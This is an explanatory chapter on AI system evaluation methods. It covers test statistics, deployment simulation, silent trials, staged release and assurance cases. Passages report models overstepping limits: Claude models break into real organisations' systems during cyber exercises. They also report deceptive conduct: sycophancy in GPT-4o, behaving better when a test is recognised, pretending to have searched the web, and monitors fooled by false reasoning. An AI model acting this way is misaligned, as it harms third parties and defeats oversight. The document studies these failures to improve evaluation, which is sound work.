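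Companies have since driven distances that seemed impractical in 2016, but did so by carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The comparison is informative partly because serious injuries are more common than deaths. It applies to mapped roads in five cities, whereas RAND's standard covers all US driving. The evidence came from cars already in service, so it could not have supported the original decision to release them.

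Even a driving record as long as Waymo's would provide little evidence about the most severe risks. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety objective that requires a frontier AI system to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer could show that a system meets this objective just by counting tests without failures, so the safety case would also need other kinds of evidence.

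### When the bound does not hold

The formula assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose the evaluators write 30 emergencies and reword each one ten times to make 300 messages. If the assistant always handles every version of an emergency the same way, they really have only 30 tests, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Usually the answers are only partly related. A standard correction divides the number of tests by:

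1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of versions of each case, and ρ measures how similar the results within a case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 messages then provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, and that a statistical model of the groups is better when the effect is large.

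Reports often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the company found problems with four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that caused problems, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

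Unrepresentative tests are a more serious problem, because running more of them does not help. If every test message uses clinical terms, 30,000 tests without a failure do not show how the system will respond to a patient who says it feels like a belt round the chest. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, since the real queries were a sample of ordinary use.

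Evaluators can correct for a known difference between test messages and real ones. Suppose 10% of the test messages contain no clinical terms, compared with 40% of real ones. Li and colleagues would count each failure on such a message four times. This works only if the evaluators know both percentages, and no weighting can make up for a group that is missing from the tests.

Grading errors also make a clean result look better than it is. If the graders notice only half of the missed emergencies, a system with a true miss rate of about 2% could still show no recorded failures in 300 cases. The two doctors in the triage plan reduce this risk, but a company that needs 30,000 cases will probably want a language model to do most of the grading.

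Li and colleagues tested a compromise in which trusted graders check a random sample of the automated judgements, and the calculation allows for the errors they find. In their experiment with coding agents, this reduced the number of trusted grades from 3,045 to 896, but the testers had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045 to reach the same level of assurance. The compromise makes sense when running a session costs much less than having an expert grade it.

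Finally, graders need a precise definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of uses by the failure rate to calculate expected failures under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. The same model can therefore have three different failure rates, so a pass mark is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

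### Average cases and stress tests

Average-case tests sample the uses that evaluators expect, in roughly their real proportions. They are the right way to estimate an overall failure rate, but they contain few examples of rare situations. In the earlier example, three in 1,000 messages described a possible heart attack, so a random sample of 300 would contain about one on average. The assistant could pass almost every test case and still fail whenever a user describes a possible heart attack.

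The triage plan partly solves this by sampling emergencies separately. Stress tests go further by concentrating on difficult or dangerous conditions, such as a confused patient who contradicts himself, a message in three languages, or a long nurse queue during a flu outbreak. They check whether the system stays safe in these conditions, but as with red teaming, the share of failures in the tests is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

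Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study written for the European Commission's research service, that fixed tests may miss unforeseen and complex harmful interactions, and that expert attackers may get around them. The study recommends red teaming as well. To control costs, it would reserve the most expensive tests for models that exceed a preset level of ability or will be used in high-risk fields.

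How strongly a passed stress test suggests that a model is safe depends on the testers' skill. Kaur imagines a red team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If its attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failed attack lowers the odds by only a third. Evaluators should therefore try the same attack on a model known to have the fault and one known to be acceptable. They should also count a whole red-team campaign as one test, since each attempt builds on the last.

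Repeated sampling connects the two kinds of test. A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, including requests that looked safe in a single run. They then used the pattern among the ten riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest request in a much larger set would be.

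In forecasts of misuse across 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a system with no misuse in testing may still be misused at scale. It is too rough for setting a precise pass mark, particularly as the method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, which would not hold if attackers learned from failed attempts.

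### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company saw possible risks to mental health.

Several changes had looked beneficial individually, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

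Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it.

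OpenAI decided to go ahead with the launch because users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

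### When a warning conflicts with a passed test

The main tests did not measure sycophancy, so their results did not contradict the testers' unease. The A/B test was particularly weak evidence against the warning. It measured whether people liked the model, and flattery could have raised that score by making them like it more. Before treating a passed test as evidence against a warning, a team should ask whether the result would have been different if the warning were true.

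If not, the team needs a new test. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and written new ones on similar subjects. People who did not know which version had written each answer could then have counted how often the old and new versions endorsed a bad idea. The previous version was still available, so a short delay would have done little harm.

The rule about fixing criteria in advance exists mainly to stop a team from lowering the standard to get a pass. Adding a test at this stage does not create that danger if the test can only delay or block the release. It can still be unfair or wasteful, for example if opponents of a release keep inventing new tests until the system fails one. The team should therefore write down the pass mark for the extra test before running it.

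A stronger argument against giving every uneasy tester a veto is that testers may dislike a change simply because it is unfamiliar, and blocking an update can keep an older, less safe version in use. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case does not show how reliable such doubts are.

A sensible compromise is to let a warning pause a release without deciding whether it goes ahead. The release plan can state who may call a pause, how long it lasts and who then decides whether to release. The decision-maker should record the reasons for overriding a warning, and the company can later check how often the warnings were right. A pause should require less evidence when the possible harm is more severe and less reversible. A small trial with willing users is another option, but it needs measures that can detect the suspected problem.

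OpenAI's own changes go further in one respect, because it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and planned to run an opt-in early trial in some cases.

### Who runs the evaluation

OpenAI's testers and managers all worked for the company that made the launch decision. Developers know their systems best, but they lose money when a release is late. In Kaur's view, better methods cannot remove this conflict of interest. Buhl and colleagues describe a typical process for a safety case, in which the developer prepares the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

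In the eye-disease trials, outside reading centres handled the crucial step of deciding who had the disease, and in the AEYE-DS studies the graders did not know the program's answers. But employees of the companies that made the programs helped to write both papers. Outside grading prevents a company from marking its own system's answers, but the company can still choose a favourable question or group of patients.

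Outside researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. To limit bias, Gringras used automated scoring, hid the models' identities from the scorer and ran every model through the same code. The main result also held with Opus left out. Gringras still recommends that another team repeat the work with software built using a different model.

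Some contracts prohibit outside evaluation altogether. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for its AI platform on terms that prohibited any "test or review". The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests buyers should check for such clauses and may be able to refuse them. US federal agencies already have instructions to keep their right to test, as part of the legal duties described later.

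To evaluate a release properly, outsiders need the frozen configuration itself. Evaluators of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, tested early snapshots, so their results applied only indirectly to the final model. They also need to:

- switch the safeguards on and off
- run enough tests to support the claim, which may mean tens of thousands
- see the system's actions as well as its final answers
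- know enough about the training data to judge whether the test has leaked
- publish unfavourable results.

These forms of access can conflict with a developer's need to protect its model. Google DeepMind's encryption pilot, described earlier, protects both sides' material, but an evaluator who cannot inspect the model may still struggle to explain a failure.

Recent outside testing of frontier models includes work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Kaur finds that such testing focuses more on whether good behaviour carries over to new kinds of test than on sample size or resemblance to real use. Larger samples and more realistic tests cost money, and Ho and colleagues name resources and independence as the central obstacles to useful evaluation. A completely independent evaluator with two days and a limited number of queries may still be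 unable to support a claim about rare failures. The evaluator's report should state how much time and access it had, so that the decision-maker does not mistake a brief search for strong evidence of safety.

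## Validating performance in realistic conditions

Even an independent evaluator with plenty of time can get a misleading result if the test differs too much from everyday use. In operational validation, evaluators check whether the system safely does what its users need in conditions close to real use. Greater realism usually makes the evidence more relevant, but it also makes the system's mistakes more likely to hurt someone.

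### From simulation to staged release

The table lists five methods from the least to the most realistic, with the triage assistant as the example.

| Method | What is real | What is imitated | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: actors or another model play the patients | The assistant | Patients, symptoms and consequences | Nobody, as long as the test cannot reach real systems |
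| Replay: the assistant answers messages that patients sent in the past | The assistant and the messages | The rest of the conversation, because the patients cannot reply | Nobody directly, but evaluators handle private records |
| Silent running: the assistant answers live messages, and only evaluators see the answers | Live messages, software connections and workload | The effect of the advice on patients and nurses | Patients, if the trial disrupts the existing service |
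| Supervised pilot: a nurse approves each answer before the patient sees it | Patients, nurses and their decisions | Unsupervised use | Patients, if the nurse overlooks a mistake |
| Staged release: a few patients use the assistant unsupervised, then more | Everything, for those patients | Nothing, but early users may be unusual | Patients and anyone who depends on them |

Developers normally work down the table, so that the cheaper and safer methods catch most faults before they reach patients. For some systems, testing stops at the first row. SMIRK, the emergency brake, was tested only in a simulator, and its developers limited their safety claim accordingly.

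### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large-scale use of replay. OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each message.
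2. Remove the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
4. Fix the instructions for the automated graders, then measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

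The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

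For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were using for comparison, and both corrections made their method look less impressive.

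### How accurate the forecasts were

A new forecasting method should outperform alternatives that take less work, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two. The first was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", past user messages that had led models to misbehave. The second was the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

Deployment simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rates of harmful content that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). The gap was smaller when smaller changes were included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

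OpenAI reports that the forecasts of exact rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 messages, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7.

The simulation found it harder to outperform a baseline that assumed no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline to the true rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it was no better overall on the preregistered statistical test. One reason is that GPT-5.4 resembled its predecessor in many respects. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Before a release, though, developers don't know which behaviours will change. A large forecast change is a good reason to investigate, but the forecast alone is weak evidence that a behaviour has become safer.

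The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The same behaviour is also the main evidence that replay can uncover new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. Replay could expose the fault even if the earlier conversations didn't contain it, because the new model produced it in its own replies. But finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how well the search would find others.

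OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000, a behaviour at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing. The search for unknown faults is less sensitive. With about 700,000 real conversations from GPT-5.4, the researchers could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about once in 35,000. That limit assumes that the search detects anything that appears at least ten times. Developers still need red teaming and stress tests for rarer dangers.

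### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people send different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to messages its own users had sent. Any difference from its real behaviour on those messages had to come mainly from the simulated service.

Differences between the imitation and the live service explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Web searches and other tools are harder to imitate because their results keep changing.

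Changes in users' messages mattered less in these releases, but they were still noticeable. The rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. The researchers therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations. Even those may be a poor guide when a model gains a major new ability, since past messages don't show how people would use it.

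### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because each action can change what happens next. One coding session may involve hundreds of commands to outside tools. Running those commands on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same work. They used another language model to imitate the tools and gave it access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of some network services.

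To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a separate model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own users' sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real sessions. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 were less accurate than those for GPT-5.4 in most categories.

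These checks are encouraging, especially since Anthropic struggled to imitate long sessions in its 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview. But the imitation works best when the new model acts much like the old one, because the original session then provides more material to copy.

Outside evaluators usually cannot see private conversations, so the same researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found far larger errors for the behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tool use. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, which makes them a poor substitute for long working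 sessions. For ordinary chat, the public data give outsiders a rough but useful check on a developer's claims.

### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replay over invented scenarios is that the conversations look real. This matters because a model that can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, and the results could then be misleading.

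Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and searched it for any thoughts about how people oversee or grade the model. The table compares real and replayed conversations with two sets of traditional alignment tests, one for scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) and one for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly).

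| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning mentions oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It also identified at least 98.9% of ordinary ability tests, including mathematics problems, but GPT-5.2's reasoning on those never mentioned an alignment test. Recognising a mathematics exam need not change a model's answer, but recognising a test of honesty is more worrying because the model may be honest only during the test.

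A model can also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such cases in Claude Mythos Preview with a method that translates the model's internal activity into words. It found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In a sample of real coding sessions by staff, similar signs appeared in seven of about 2,700 replies. The 29% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures of nearly 100%, because OpenAI asked a model to classify each transcript, while Anthropic looked for thoughts that arose without prompting.

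Anthropic then suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped with more harmful requests, but stayed below the level of Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluation awareness had therefore made the test results look somewhat better than they should have. The suppression may have been incomplete, so the full effect could be larger.

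### When a model mistakes reality for a test

The opposite mistake can harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during exercises. The exercises required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open.

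Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

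The three models in the first report behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
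- An internal research model entered another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were real.

The organisations had not agreed to take part in any test. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions when it contacted them.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe what their instructions said. By September it had changed its mind. Researchers had replayed parts of the sessions with altered evidence and found that Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was clearer that the systems were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task. It also said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they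 believed.

The internal model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model usually carried on with the attack when researchers repeated the session from the same point.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since built one with a simulated internet. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

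These percentages are hard to apply to real situations. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations would be less dangerous than one that also does so in reality, but Mythos 5 had already confused the two. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

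### Planning a realistic test safely

Before these incidents, Anthropic had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment to contain its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out additional precautions for itself and its partners, which apply to most tests of capable agents:

- Disconnect the test from the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
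- Make sure that the task has a permitted solution. An agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the limits.
- State which systems and actions the model may use, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as fake.
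- Monitor the test while it runs, and stop it automatically if the model leaves the permitted area.

Live monitoring matters because each run involved in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The monitor must also work when the model's explanation of its actions is false. When Anthropic applied one of its existing monitors to the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about half. Evaluators should therefore test monitors on cases in which a model gives a plausible but false explanation.

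Isolation makes a test less realistic, and evaluators sometimes have good reasons to allow internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed it in a separate test, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet then too. Before such a test, evaluators should identify outsiders who could be affected and plan how to detect contact with them and repair any damage. EU officials have reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain their tests.

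### Adding the people who will use the system

Even a perfect replay of past messages leaves out how people respond to the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

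The researchers gave the full descriptions to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of these models or any other method they would normally use at home, such as a web search. Each participant imagined having the problem, chose a course of action and named possible conditions. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

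| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better at choosing what to do than the comparison group, who used their own methods. They did worse at naming a relevant condition, with the comparison group having 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

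The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. People also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received, perhaps because about two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong.

Two cheaper tests, multiple-choice questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted this. A model could score over 80% on multiple-choice medical questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, the results were better and less varied, and only weakly related to the real participants' results.

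The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it differently or take the advice more seriously. The models are also old now, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The comparison is still useful for the triage assistant. Under its release plan, evaluators use real messages but grade only the assistant's advice, so they should also measure whether patients understand the advice and intend to follow it.

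### Running silently beside the existing process

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while staff work as usual and don't see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to test, without affecting care, how a model copes with conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Silent trials can also expose practical faults, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists missing inputs, slow results and too many alerts as examples.

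*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how performance can fall at this stage. The system searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system, including inflammation of the lungs and heart. It records how severe each side effect is, whether the doctor attributes it to the drug and how certain the doctor is.

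The researchers first tested the system on 263 stored notes that experts had labelled, then ran it silently in a hospital system for three months in 2025, on 884 new notes. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. The F1 score for attribution fell from 0.92–0.94 on the stored notes to 0.77 on the new ones, and the score for certainty fell from 0.93–0.94 to 0.80. On severity, the system agreed with the human reviewers on 62% of the new notes.

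The researchers attribute the decline to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of patients. The trial does not show how much each change contributed. A hospital that relied on the earlier scores would have expected too much of the system. Because the trial was silent, the extra mistakes did not affect anyone's treatment.

For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether a system helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly establish a reduction in workload or reporting time. Gallifant and colleagues studied this separately with 17 research staff and 20 notes. Each person labelled some notes alone and others with the system's suggestions, in a randomised order.

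With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. Staff were also somewhat more likely to get a note completely right, and they agreed with one another much more often, perhaps partly because everyone saw the same suggestions, including the wrong ones. These trained staff benefited from a system whose performance had declined in the silent trial, whereas the public in Bean's study gained little from models that did well alone. Test results for a model on its own are therefore a poor guide to how well people will do with it.

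### From supervised pilot to staged release

In a supervised pilot, the system's output affects real cases, but a person can step in. For the triage assistant, nurses could review every answer before it reaches a patient and record each one they change. Those records would give a first estimate of how often patients would receive bad advice without supervision. The estimate will be too low if tired or overly trusting nurses approve mistakes, so a second clinician should check a random sample of approved answers.

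Supervision reduces harm but does not eliminate it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study of self-driving cars on public roads, counts 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police. A person was supervising the car in 25 of them.

In a staged release, developers remove that supervision for a small group first. They can limit the number of users, the places or the tasks, and expand only if the results are good. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to selected partners.

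A small first stage limits the damage but may miss rare failures. Suppose the triage assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A first stage of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of showing no such failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs about 30,000 conversations, in which three patients on average would receive dangerous advice. Staged release is therefore a poor way to look for severe failures that earlier methods could have found. It also works only if the company notices failures, so the company has to follow up with patients instead of waiting for complaints.

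Before the first stage, the company should decide what results would justify expansion, what would stop the release and who can stop it. It also needs a way to reverse the release, such as keeping enough nurses on duty to take over all conversations.

### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's city-by-city expansion of its driverless taxis shows what a long staged release can establish. Waymo compares more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, a reduction of 82%. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

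These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone could not plausibly explain a difference that large. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With only three crashes, this estimate is less certain. Even if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

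The comparison comes from the company itself, but independent researchers have also found a large benefit. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did. In Austin, however, their crash rate was higher, so each new city needs its own evidence.

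The same applies to each new type of road. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways. If the June figures use the same standard, they provide little evidence about freeway driving.

Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. If a driverless car entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction and left without hitting anyone, the injury figures would stay the same. To detect such behaviour, a company has to record events such as entering closed roads or disobeying police, and test unusual closures on a test track before carrying passengers through them.

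A company that expands in stages can also undo one stage at a time. If it found such a problem on freeways, it could withdraw from them and continue on city streets, provided it had good evidence of safety there.

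## Building the assurance case as evidence arrives

If Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued in cities, it would need to know which of its safety claims still held. An assurance case makes this easier to work out if the developer starts it early and revises it as results come in.

Engineers traditionally issue an assurance case in three versions. They write the preliminary version after agreeing on the requirements, and it consists mostly of claims and plans for testing them. The interim version adds results from early designs and tests. The operational version supports the decision to put the system into use, and the developer keeps it up to date from then on.

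*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar sequence for US military AI, in which developers prepare for assurance, establish it and then maintain it. Developers first plan how they will build the assurance case and keep it valid. Approval depends on keeping the case valid, because retraining can change a model after release and the conditions of use can also change.

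### A short case for the emergency brake

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell an emergency brake for use on rural roads in clear daylight. Its design is similar to that of SMIRK, which ran only in a simulator. The assurance case concerns dangerous encounters, in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless the driver or the brake acts. The carmaker claims that cars with the brake will hit the pedestrian in at most two of every 1,000 such encounters. A full case would also need a claim about ghost braking.

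Four smaller claims support the main one, and the evidence for each grows from version to version.

| Claim | Preliminary version | Interim version | Operational version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker has covered the right hazards | A hazard analysis identifies missed pedestrians and ghost braking | Component tests add a cause: the system rejects people in unfamiliar clothing | Track tests reveal no new hazards, and the carmaker sets up a way for drivers to report them |
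| The parts meet their requirements | Requirements and test plans | The camera, radar and brakes pass separate tests | The carmaker repeats the tests on the production version |
| The risk from the whole brake is low enough | A calculation from target figures | Simulator results | The brake fails in 20 of 1,000 track runs |
| The assumptions hold in use | A list of assumptions and ways to check them | In a driving simulator, 95% of drivers brake in time when the system does not | A plan for collecting field data, then the data themselves |

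The calculation in the third row assumes that the brake fails in at most 3% of dangerous encounters, and that the driver brakes in time in 95% of those cases. The expected number of collisions in 1,000 encounters is then:

1,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5

This is below the limit of two. The track result supports the 3% figure, since 20 failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% upper limit of 2.9%. But the calculation also assumes that the driver's failures are unrelated to the brake's. Low sun could blind the driver and the camera at the same time, so the carmaker should test for that separately.

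Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for a gap in another. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, excellent component tests do not help. Even a thorough hazard analysis does not produce a failure rate. Developers can use field data to check assumptions about drivers and roads, but those data arrive too late to support the first release.

The early versions will have gaps, which the carmaker should record as open doubts. One might be that the track tests used dummies, which do not hesitate or turn back as people do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that developers must deal with every doubt they have identified, and that no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some minor doubts will always remain.

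### A late result that overturns an early claim

Suppose the brake goes on sale and some owners let the carmaker record their driving. After a year, analysts have recordings of 400 dangerous encounters. They judge that the driver would have braked in time without help in 240 of them, or 60%. The simulator study had suggested 95%, but each driver took part for only an afternoon. Over several months, owners have come to rely on the brake and look away from the road more often. The expected number of collisions is now:

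1,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12

This is six times the limit, although the brake works as well as before. The component and track results are still accurate, and the hazard analysis already includes missed pedestrians. The assumption about drivers was wrong, which made the 3% requirement too lenient. To bring collisions back to two, the carmaker would have to cut the brake's failures to 0.5% of encounters or find a way to keep drivers attentive.

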